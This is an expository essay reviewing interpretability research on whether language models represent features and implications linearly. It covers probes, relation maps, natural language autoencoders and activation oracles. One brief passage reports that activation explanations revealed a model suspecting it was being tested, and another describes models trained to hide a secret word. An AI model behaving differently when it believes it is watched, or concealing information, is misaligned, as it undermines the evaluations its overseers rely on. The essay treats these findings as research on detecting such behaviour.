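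These shapes are evidence against the idea that every feature has one direction, but they barely weaken claim A. A circle has a definite location in activation space, just as a direction does. The seven days are also the corners of a heptagon, so a linear probe with a suitable cut-off can still pick out any one of them. The circle even makes some implications easier to compute, because going three days ahead is the same rotation from any starting day. A model that can perform seven rotations can therefore answer all 49 questions of the form "which day is *n* days after this one?" without storing 49 answers. But a successful probe for tomorrow's weekday would not show that the model had worked it out, because a probe can read tomorrow's weekday from the two coordinates as easily as today's, even if the model never performs the rotation.

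Curves are harder to handle for methods that assume features are directions. In one of Goodfire's examples, the activations place words along a curve according to how well they rhyme with "-ore", from *door* at one end to *wire* at the other. A sparse autoencoder split the curve into 23 features. Their automatic labels, none of which referred to rhyme, included words beginning with "Port", the word "Corporate", and terms for the parties in legal opinions, such as "Petitioner", at the start of a sentence.

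Goodfire also trained a small image model to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car drives around a valley. The car's position formed a curve in the activations. When the researchers moved an activation along this curve, the predicted car moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the picture became garbled or the car jumped elsewhere. Although this was not a language model, the result shows that an intervention along a straight line can fail even when the network represents the feature.

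### Frequent in the training data

If only some features get a direction, they may be the ones the commenter calls "salient". Salient could mean that a feature comes up often in the training data, helps to predict text, or stands out in the activations.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied about two dozen factual relations, such as a country's largest city. For each relation, they used eight examples to fit a single linear map from a subject's vector in a middle layer to the vector from which the model produces the answer. They then used the map to edit subjects' vectors, so that a model asked about one country would answer with another country's city. They compared how often this worked with how often the subject and answer appeared together in the training data.

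The success rate rose with how often a relation's subject and answer had appeared together in training, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was weaker for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). The success rate averaged above 90% for relations whose pairs had appeared together, on average, at least about 1,000 times in the training data of OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In saved copies of the OLMo models from different stages of training, the result was the same whether a relation crossed the threshold early or late.

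Of the five relations Merullo and colleagues highlight, a linear map worked best in the fully trained models for a country's largest city, fourth best for a company's chief executive, and worst for a star's constellation. Lee and colleagues summarise the study as showing that countries and their capitals, which often appear together, have a linear map, while companies and their chief executives, which appear together less often, do not.

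A model can recall facts without such a map, as with stars and their constellations. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but edits with the linear map worked only 44% of the time. The model must have the facts in some usable form that a single linear map captures badly.

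These results are correlations, because retraining the models on altered data would have cost too much. The thresholds are also averages over whole relations, so they don't show that each fact needs a thousand mentions. For eight commonsense relations, such as a fruit's outside colour, the correlation was only 0.42, perhaps because counting words that appear together is a poor way to count mentions of such facts.

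Frequency is still a useful guide to which implications might have a linear form. Many texts mention the Eiffel Tower and France together, but hardly any mention Ann together with her employer's closest rival. If the pattern extends to chains of facts, the implication from the tower to France should have a linear form in the model, while the one from Ann to the rival company should not. Merullo and colleagues did not test this, because they studied only relations that people commonly state outright.

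### Useful for prediction

A feature can be common without helping to predict the next token. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) derives a rule that accounts for both commonness and usefulness for prediction. Language models are trained to reduce *cross-entropy*, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The theory assumes a fixed set of candidate directions and too few dimensions to keep them all. In the simplest case, with candidates at right angles to one another, training favours those with the highest product of commonness and usefulness.

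Suppose, for illustration, that we measure a feature's commonness by the share of texts in which it is present and its usefulness by the number of bits it saves in each of those texts, then multiply the two to get a score. A feature that is present in one text out of ten and saves 0.01 bits scores 0.001, twice as much as one that is present in one text out of 10,000 and saves 5 bits. A feature for the effect of a failed harvest on the king's finances might be very helpful in the few texts that discuss it, but those texts would have to be common enough to make up for all the others. This is a more exact version of the forum reply's argument that training should favour one shared feature where many predictions depend on the same thing.

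When the candidates are not at right angles, training preserves a *subspace*, a set of directions together with all their mixtures, and the theory does not single out the direction a person would call "royalty". Linear probes could best read the directions the theory picked out, both in artificial settings and in pretrained language models. Those directions were also the most effective for steering a model's behaviour, but the paper reports this only for the artificial settings.

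*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) shows how such a preference develops during training in a simpler model. It solves the equations for small linear networks that receive objects with two properties, shape and colour. The inputs may also carry the combination of the two, much as the product *ab* recorded whether Ann and Ben were in the same city. The representation of each of these three features grows at a rate proportional to the feature's strength in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the targets, the outputs the network is trained to produce. If no target depends on the combination, its representation does not grow, even though the inputs contain it. This is consistent with the idea that implications that don't help prediction get no representation of their own, although these networks are very different from language models.

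Yang and colleagues also treat linearity as a matter of degree. They measure the direction from circles to squares once among red objects and once among blue ones, and take the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A cosine of 1 means a probe trained on red objects has exactly the right direction for blue ones. If the combination of shape and colour is a quarter as strong as shape alone, in both the inputs and the targets, the cosine ends up at 0.6. In an image network they trained, the cosine rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

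A model may keep a feature because it is useful, but the feature could still take a form that linear probes cannot read. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that next-token prediction and gradient descent together promote linear forms. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) emphasize the architecture, in which several components read the residual stream by taking weighted sums. Under their theorem, any feature that such a component decodes must lie in a fixed subspace. This is nearly true by definition, because the theorem covers only features that a fixed weighted sum can recover in every context.

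They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its usual linear output step with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. A network can therefore solve a task using information that a linear probe mostly misses, at least when the network's output step is nonlinear.

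Truth is a feature whose usefulness can be calculated. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) does this for an artificial language in which a passage is truthful with probability ρ. Truthful passages give each subject its correct attribute, and the others give it a random one. A model that has memorised the facts and keeps track of whether a passage is truthful makes perfect predictions in the truthful ones and has to guess in the rest. A model that doesn't keep track has to hedge everywhere. If there are very many possible attributes, the advantage of keeping track comes to about

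−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per attribute. This is a full bit if half of the passages are truthful, but only 0.08 bits if 99% of them are. On this account, a model trained almost entirely on true statements would have little reason to represent truth.

### Prominent in the activations

If "salient" only meant prominent in the activations, claim A would be true almost by definition, since prominent features are easy to detect. The more interesting question is whether the prominent features are the ones researchers want to find.

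Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, hoped that this would hold for truth. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, starts with a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. The researchers run both copies through the model. From each "Yes" activation they subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations, and they do the same for "No", so that the two words themselves no longer separate the copies. They then fit a linear probe that gives each copy a probability of being true, *p*₁ for "Yes" and *p*₀ for "No". The probe receives no correct answers. The fitting only makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over all the questions:

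(*p*₁ + *p*₀ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₀)²

The left-hand term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. The right-hand term is zero if one of them is zero, and it prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

On average over ten datasets and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. An even simpler method, which finds the direction in which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations vary most, reached 70.1%. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is often a salient feature, meaning that it accounts for much of the variation between the two copies.

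Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the formula is not specific to truth. If the questions are divided into two groups in any way, for example by whether they have an even number of letters, a probe that gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" in one group, and the reverse in the other, brings both terms to zero. This proves that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that the fitting would find them.

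In experiments, the fitting found unwanted features. Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and ended each prompt at random with the word "Banana" or "Shed". The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance, 50%, while many of them identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of an expert called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In both versions, the activations still separated positive from negative reviews, but less prominently, and another feature now varied more.

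Prominence therefore depends on the experimenter's texts as well as on the model. A feature with strength *s* in a share *q* of the texts, and absent from the rest, contributes *q*(1 − *q*)*s*² to the variance of the activations. A feature of strength 1 in half of the texts contributes 0.25, while one that is ten times as strong but appears in only one text out of 10,000 contributes about 0.01. A probe trained on labelled examples might read the rare feature easily, but a method that looks for the greatest variation would miss it.

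*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies a similar problem with contrast-consistent search. Subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference, the one between "Yes" and "No", and the method then relies on knowledge being the next most salient. The paper proposes removing other distracting features before the search begins. This helps only with distractions that the removal step can separate from knowledge.

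Even if such a search always found knowledge, it would also be limited in what it could reveal about claim B. Burns and colleagues note that the search requires a model that actively evaluates whether the input is true. Every input in their experiments contained both a question and a proposed answer, so the text had already raised the question of whether the answer was true by the time they read the activations.

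## What a successful probe shows about the model

With enough labelled examples, researchers can train a probe for almost anything, including implications the text hasn't raised. If a probe succeeded on such an implication, that would seem to count against claim B, but that depends on how much a probe's success shows about the model.

### Four assumptions

Suppose a linear probe can tell from activations, with 95% accuracy on new texts, whether somebody is paying for protection. To conclude that the model represents payment for protection, one has to assume four more things:

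- The probe finds the answer in the activations and has not just memorised its training examples.
- It responds to payment for protection, and not to something that happened to go with it in the examples.
- The feature is readable because the model learned something relevant, so a network with random weights would not do as well.
- The model itself uses the feature.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a *control task*, every word gets an arbitrary label, the same one each time it occurs, and a probe learns to predict the labels. The labels are made up for the test, so the model can't have learned them, and a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. A probe's 97% accuracy on parts of speech would be weak evidence about the model if the probe also reached 92% on arbitrary labels, and more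 convincing if it reached only 70% on them.

Control tasks don't help when two features are correlated in the examples. China has disproportionately many large cities, so in a carelessly built dataset of statements about cities, those that mention China might be true more often. A probe for truth could then rely on the word "China". Researchers can correct this by balancing the dataset so that statements mentioning China are true as often as the others. It is harder to rule out that the probe responds to what most people believe, because that agrees with the truth in nearly every example.

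The assumption about random weights seems safer than the others, but a forum debate in 2023–24 about combinations of features raised doubts about it.

### Exactly one of two features

The *exclusive-or* of two features is true when exactly one of them is present. It is one of the simplest implications, since anyone who knows whether each feature is present can work it out. Let *a* be 1 if a text starts with the name Alice, and let *b* be 1 if the text contains the word "not"; each is 0 otherwise. Suppose the activations have a direction for *a*, a direction for *b* and nothing else.

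A linear probe then computes *pa* + *qb* + *c* and outputs yes if the result is positive. To get all four combinations right, it would need *p* + *c* and *q* + *c* to be positive, but *c* and *p* + *q* + *c* to be negative. Both pairs add up to *p* + *q* + 2*c*, which can't be both positive and negative. So the probe must get at least one combination wrong, and if the four are equally likely, its accuracy is at most 75%. The usual fitting procedure reaches only 50%, because the activations contain no usable information for a linear probe, as with Ann and Ben's cities.

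One participant in the debate thought it absurd that language models would make such combinations linearly readable for no obvious reason, and ran experiments on the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 to prove that they don't. The texts were true and false statements about the locations of cities, with and without "not", and each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:". Probes on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop detected whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. They did as well on every other combination tried, and the participant conceded the point.

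Another commenter had less success in preliminary tests on a different model. Probes for the name and for the sentiment of a product review both exceeded 90% accuracy, but the best probe for their exclusive-or reached only 75%. A probe could reach that accuracy with a well-placed cut-off even if the model had no direction for the exclusive-or.

If the exclusive-or of every pair of features were readable, 1,000 features would produce 499,500 exclusive-ors. Combining those in turn would bring the total to about 2 to the power of 1,000, more than any model could represent. The participants therefore looked for an explanation of why the pairs are readable that did not imply that all the larger combinations are too.

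One suggestion was *interference*. A model may compute *a* slightly differently when *b* is also present, for example because both features rely on the same attention units, whose shares have to sum to one. Suppose some unit *g* has strength 1 when either feature is present alone, but 1.9 instead of 2 when both are. A probe with weights of 20 for *g* and −19 each for *a* and *b* then gives exactly the right answer:

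| *a* | *b* | *g* | 20*g* − 19*a* − 19*b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 0 |

No part of this example is dedicated to computing the exclusive-or. A 5% shortfall is enough to make it readable, and almost any nonlinear unit that receives both features would suffice. The signal is faint, though, because the large weights also amplify noise. Independent errors of about 0.01 in each of the three readings would typically become an error of 0.33 in the result.

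The participant who ran the experiments favoured a related explanation. The exclusive-or is *a* + *b* minus twice the feature for both, so a probe can read it if the model detects both together. Detecting both is useful for "Michael" and "Jordan" but not for "Alice" and "not". However, many useful features might each correlate a little with the presence of both "Alice" and "not", and a probe could add up these weak signals.

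Others thought the combinations might be useful. Early layers run before the model has determined which combinations later layers will use, so a model might compute many in advance and discard most of them. If so, training a smaller model to imitate the larger one should remove the useless ones. Chance alone might also produce the combinations. To test this, the same participant shuffled the numbers within each of Llama's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned, and concluded that chance was not the explanation. But the evidence was not very clean, since some accuracies fell below 50%, apparently because the training and test statements were not independent.

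There was better evidence that the model represents the combinations more weakly than the individual features. Suppose someone fits a probe for *a* only on texts without *b*. In those texts, *a* always agrees with the exclusive-or of *a* and *b*, so the probe would give the two equal weight if they were equally strong. In texts with *b* they always disagree, so they would cancel out and leave the probe at 50% accuracy. Probes usually transfer better than this. For example, a probe fitted to identify true statements from Alice also worked on statements from Bob. In the Llama activations, "not" appeared along the direction of greatest variation and "Alice" along the third greatest, but their exclusive-or did not appear before the sixth.

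The debate did not settle how much each explanation contributes, but later theory has made the finding less surprising. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a single layer that approximately detects every pair among *m* features, as long as few are active at once. The layer needs about *m*^(2/3) neurons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a million features, which form about 500 billion pairs, *m*^(2/3) is 10,000. The construction proves that a network could make pairs readable with relatively few neurons, but it doesn't show that language models do this.

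These experiments mean that a successful probe for an implication is weak evidence that the model computed that implication, at least when it is a simple combination of features already present in the activations.

### Tests that a random network fails

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) extends the worry from pairs of features to almost any smooth function of the input. A wide network with random weights computes many different nonlinear functions of its input. With enough of these functions, some weighted sum of them comes close to whatever the probe is supposed to predict. This follows from older mathematics about random features, but the theorem doesn't say how wide the network has to be.

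To find out, they simulated a case in which they knew the right answer. The features were two random numbers between −1 and 1. The simulation passed them through 256 fixed random cosine waves and fed the results to a small network, which therefore never received the two numbers directly. They left some networks at their random starting weights and trained others to output the numbers. When the networks were about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly from the untrained networks as well as the trained ones.

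Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests that look at the activations as a whole.

*Reverse predictivity* turns the probe around and predicts the activations from the features. It is the share of the activations' variance that a linear function of the features accounts for:

variance due to the features ÷ (variance due to the features + all other variance)

If the features contribute a variance of 1 and everything else contributes 4, the features' share of the total variance is 0.2, even if a probe can read them perfectly. In the simulation, at a width of 1,024, this share was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights. It was 0.78 for a network trained without the penalty, although a probe read the two numbers equally well in both trained networks.

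*Spectral concentration* measures how closely the directions of greatest variation line up with the features. In the network trained with the penalty, two directions accounted for 99.6% of the variance, and both were linear in the two numbers. In the random network, the top two directions accounted for 25%, and the rest was spread over hundreds of others.

*Transfer* means fitting the probe under one set of conditions and testing it under another. This test distinguished trained networks from random ones well at small and moderate widths, but the widest random networks did almost as well as the trained ones.

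The real models in the study are all vision models. To test one of them, DINOv3, the researchers drew scenes of people and animals in two visual styles and used probes to predict each figure's position. The probes explained 88% of the variation in position. For the same architecture with random weights, they explained 33%, or 66% with better tuning. Reverse predictivity was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random one. When the researchers tested the probes on the other visual style, the correlation between predicted and actual positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the random one. Training had clearly made the positions easier to predict, but most of the variation in the activations was unrelated to position.

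Kutluozen and colleagues expect the tests to work unchanged on language models, but low scores there would need careful interpretation. If a model has 1,000 independent features that vary equally, each accounts for a thousandth of the variance, so reverse predictivity for any one of them will be close to zero even if it has a good direction. Claim A requires only that researchers can find such a direction, so a comparison with a random network is more relevant to it than the feature's share of the variance.

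None of these tests shows that the model uses the feature. Showing that requires an intervention. With a direction *v* of length one, researchers can add a multiple of it to the activation *x*, or remove it by replacing *x* with *x* − (*v* · *x*)*v*. Adding *v* tests whether it is enough to change the output, while removing it tests whether the model depends on it. The two results can differ. In one experiment on the model Gemma 2, a direction for refusing requests detected refusals well, and adding or subtracting it changed how often the model refused, but removing it made refusals 3 percentage points more common. The direction apparently mixed refusal with other differences between the two sets of prompts used to find it. After the experimenter corrected for the largest source of variation within each set, removing the new direction cut refusals by 17 percentage points.

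Even removing a feature isn't conclusive, because later layers may rebuild it. But a feature that passes both interventions is much more likely to be part of the model's computation than one that a probe can merely read.

### Language models that describe activations

A linear probe predicts only the property its labels define. Since 2024, researchers have also trained language models to take activations as input and describe them in words. Their descriptions can include things that nobody thought to label. But these models are also far more powerful decoders than a probe's weighted sum, and they draw on their own knowledge.

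In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced *natural language autoencoders*, which learn without labels. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, each consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives a single activation vector *h* in place of a word and writes a short text *z* about it. The *reconstructor* sees only *z* and produces a vector *r*(*z*). Training reduces the average of

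‖*h* − *r*(*z*)‖²

by rewarding the verbaliser for texts from which the reconstructor gets close to *h*. At the start, both copies learned from summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a model might be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This kept the explanations readable, but it also gave the verbaliser a particular idea of what explanations should contain. The reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the variance after this stage and 60–80% after full training.

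When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the method's explanation at the line break already mentioned "rabbit". In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without comment, and the explanations suggested that it had worked this out before the tool replied. An independent analysis found features for numbers ending in 91 that were active while the model was still reading the problem. This computation came before the tool's answer but not before the question, so it doesn't contradict claim B.

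The verbaliser may also detect a model's suspicion of being tested when that suspicion doesn't appear in its output. Anthropic's summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark produced explanations that referred to being tested, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

But explanations often contain false details. One explanation for the couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims that recurred at several token positions were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating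 and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced this rate by adding a short final stage in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague.

*Activation oracles* answer questions about activations instead of describing them freely. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained them on about a million examples. Some asked about hidden instructions given to a model, others asked yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and others asked for the words just before or after the activations. They then tested the oracles on twenty copies of Gemma 2 that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model.

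Oracles tend to give an answer even without good grounds for one, because they aren't trained to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' accuracy by ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

### Telling the model's inferences from the reader's

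Suppose a verbaliser receives an activation from the text about the farmers who pay the king, and writes that a bad harvest would leave the king poorer. The model may have already drawn this conclusion, or the activation may have encoded information about only the farmers, the king and the payment, and the verbaliser inferred the rest.

The autoencoder's training doesn't rule this out. A remark about harvests and royal income fits few texts besides this one, so it could help the reconstructor find the right activation even if the activation contained nothing about harvests. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general objection that a good reconstruction shows only that a description is enough to identify an activation, and the description may still be wrong about what the activation does. Bazzani and Mossing found some support for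 this objection. In their longer training runs, the reconstructions kept improving while the explanations became less informative about how the model had solved mathematics problems and when a passage's author had lived.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could infer more than the activation encodes. They think this is less likely than when the model is asked a follow-up question, because the verbaliser receives one vector instead of the whole text. This restriction helps, but one vector from a late layer can encode much of the text's meaning, and a capable language model can draw a simple conclusion from little information.

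One experiment gives direct evidence that readers fill in what the model did not work out. An oracle for Qwen3-8B received the model's activations from the text of competition mathematics problems. The oracle often wrote a fluent solution that ended in the right answer, and did so about as often when Qwen3-8B itself got the problem badly wrong.

Several checks can help to separate the two.

Leaving out the activations tests whether a trained reader needs them to answer a question. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested a reader on the activations of Llama 3.1 with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. The reader averaged 64%, and so did the ordinary model when given the text and the question but no activations. With another model, Ministral, the reader got 61% and the text alone 68%. Such questions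 can't show that a reader has access to anything beyond the text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to rebuild the text from the activations, and answers based on the rebuilt text were about as good as the reader's for most kinds of question.

Bazzani and Mossing, however, asked Qwen3-8B to judge the native language of an essay's author, and it was more accurate when it read a few explanations of its own activations than when it read the essay. The activations evidently contained something helpful, but the verbaliser that wrote the explanations could have learned to infer the native language from cues that the model itself had not combined.

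**Testing a reader is more useful when the model knows something the reader does not.** When Li and colleagues used a reader that knew facts the studied model lacked, the reader tended to supply those facts itself. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes running the same text through three copies of a model, each trained to conceal a different word. The reader's explanations named three different words, although the text was the same, so the reader could not have been only reconstructing the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of each such copy and recovered the hidden word for most copies.

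These models were giving hints about the word, so it was relevant to their task. Karvonen and colleagues came closer to testing whether an oracle can read facts that the prompt doesn't call for. They trained models on facts about invented people, then gave them only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for that person's favourite food, sport and so on. The oracle, which had not been trained on these facts, was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained reader was right about 5% of the time on the open models. When asked for the facts, the models answered correctly over 80% of the time.

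The same design could test whether an oracle can read a fact that is only implied by what the model learned. Researchers would teach a model that Ann works for a company and, separately, who that company's closest rival is. If an oracle that knew neither fact could name the rival from the activations at Ann's name, it could not have supplied the link from the company to its rival itself. A failure would be much weaker evidence, because the oracles already miss most of the facts that the models learned directly.

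Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims from explanations of a model's activations and measured how much worse the activations reconstructed from those explanations became. Removing true claims about the text worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the results for single texts were too noisy to show whether a given claim was true. They also changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout an explanation, changed related words to match, and converted the original and edited versions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's activations, the model ended a couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

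In a similar experiment, a system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced a vector that made the model give more odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the model had a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit would work equally well if the state only represented the instructions or was a disposition towards certain outputs. Either way, the result shows that the model can use the edited content, but it doesn't quite show that the model had already derived the original.

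A negative result also bears on claim B. In later work cited by Bazzani and Mossing, Karvonen and colleagues used several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. None did better than a method that used only the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would do in other circumstances. We would expect this if a model works out what it would do only when the circumstances arise, but the methods may also have missed information that was there.

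### Truth probes

If activations have a direction for truth, researchers might be able to use a single probe for it to check any implication, without training a new probe for each.

But like contrast-consistent search, a truth probe judges a statement that the model has just read. To test whether the model "knows" that a bad harvest would make the king poorer, someone has to run the model on that sentence, and the model may not have computed the conclusion until then. The same limit applies to activation oracles, whose training includes judging whether a statement is true from activations near the end of that statement.

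Truth probes can still show how well a model evaluates an implication after reading it, if they respond to truth in sentences of different logical forms. Negation is a difficult case because a probe may respond to the exclusive-or of truth and negation instead of to truth itself. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The product *tn* represents the exclusive-or, and it shows whether the claim without its "not" is true. For example, "Chicago is not in Madagascar" is true, so *t* is +1, but *tn* is −1 because "Chicago is in Madagascar" is false. A model may well have to compute this product to work out whether the negated sentence is true.

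If the activations carry both *t* and *tn*, a probe fitted only on ordinary statements can't tell them apart. On negated statements they have opposite signs, and if *tn* is stronger, the probe will systematically mistake true for false. In the forum experiments on Llama 2, truth probes transferred poorly from ordinary statements to negated ones. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found both kinds of direction in several models and separated them by fitting the probe on both ordinary and negated statements.

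Results from 2025 are more encouraging but uneven. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao et al., 2025) found that not every model has a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models tend to have better ones, particularly under negation. Probes trained on simple statements also generalised to logical transformations of those statements and to answers to questions. If a probe works on conjunctions such as "Paris is in France and Chicago is in Madagascar", where one part is true and the other false, that is evidence that the direction tracks the truth of the whole sentence.

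Inference from a premise is closer to claim B. In *Truth-Value Judgment in Language Models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) placed supporting or contradicting sentences before a hypothesis and measured where the hypothesis fell along the truth direction. The probes responded to these premises, but often also to context that should have made no difference. When the researchers moved a premise's activations along the truth direction, the hypothesis that followed from it or contradicted it tended to move too. So the model appears to use this direction when it draws a conclusion from what it has read, at least when the conclusion is already in its input.

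## What a model's representation of a name already contains

If a probe can read the owner of Beats Music from the activations at "Music", the model must have computed the owner before any question about it, because those activations cannot depend on later words. One such attribute would refute the simplest reading of claim B, which is that models encode only what a text mentions and work out everything else when asked.

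### Three steps from a name to an answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is *Apple*. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

To find out when information reaches the end of the prompt, the researchers blocked the last position from attending to certain earlier positions, over several neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the words outside the name, here "is owned by", lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the name lowered it by up to 60%, but in later layers. The last position therefore receives the relation first and information about the company afterwards.

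By then, the activations at the name have changed a great deal. Geva and colleagues took the vector at the name's last token and converted it into a ranking of the whole vocabulary, using the step that a model normally applies after its final layer. For Iron Man, the highest-ranked tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Their measure of this enrichment is the *attributes rate*:

attributes rate = top 50 tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject ÷ 50

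The count leaves out common words. The rate rose from layer to layer, to nearly 50%. It was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the name's token vectors before the first layer. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks at the name's last token cut the rate by about 88%, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30%. Each feed-forward block processes only one position at a time, so most of these words must come from the weights and not from the surrounding text.

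The attributes rate counts associations, whether or not they are facts. For example, GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

In the last step, attention at the end of the prompt extracts the attribute that the relation specifies. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, attention in at least one layer added a vector whose top token was the right answer. In the name's own vector, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average out of some 50,000 tokens, so the name's vector favours the answer over most of the vocabulary but doesn't identify it. Later layers may also supply part of the fact, since in 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention unit already linked a token of the name to the answer.

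Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, found the same order in four newer models by copying activations from one prompt to another. Suppose one prompt asks for the language of Japan and another for the capital of France. Agarwal copied the vector at the end of the first prompt to the end of the second. When the vector came from the middle layers, the model usually produced "French", so the vector contained the relation (language) but not yet the country. At the best layer of each model, answers like "French" appeared in 79–86% of cases and answers like "Japanese" in at most 11%. The vector began to determine the particular answer 10 to 16 layers after it began to determine the relation.

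Copying the vector at the country's name instead changed the answer in 90–100% of cases, even in the earliest layers. Agarwal describes this as "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge". But before the first layer, replacing the vector for France with the one for Japan is the same as changing the word. A changed answer at that depth shows that the vector identifies the country, but the model may still have to look up the capital.

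### One linear map for each relation

The linear maps that Merullo and colleagues used to study the effect of data frequency came from Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. Let *s* be the vector at the last token of a name in a middle layer, and *o* the final vector at the end of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", the method looks for a matrix *W* and a vector *b* that work for every musician:

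*o* ≈ β*Ws* + *b*

Researchers calculate the matrix *W* from the model itself. For one musician, they calculate how much each entry of *o* would change if each entry of *s* changed slightly. The table of these rates is called the *Jacobian*, and *W* is its average over eight musicians. The vector *b* is the average of *o* − *Ws*. This map understates the differences between musicians, so the factor β, which is greater than 1, enlarges them. Hernandez and colleagues then applied the map to new musicians and checked whether the map's top token matched the model's answer.

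They tried 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J. For 48% of the relations, the map matched the model for most subjects. It did worst on relations whose answers were names of people or companies. For a company's chief executive, no linear method matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J gave the right name for 69 companies. The maps also did much worse on token vectors from before the first layer, so they depend on the enrichment that Geva and colleagues described.

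Inverting a map gives a way to change the model's answers. To make the model answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar, one can add *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*) to the vector for Davis, where *W* is the map's matrix and *o* and *o*′ are the output vectors for Davis and Cat Stevens. For almost all relations, these edits produced the intended answer more often than the map correctly predicted the model's answer.

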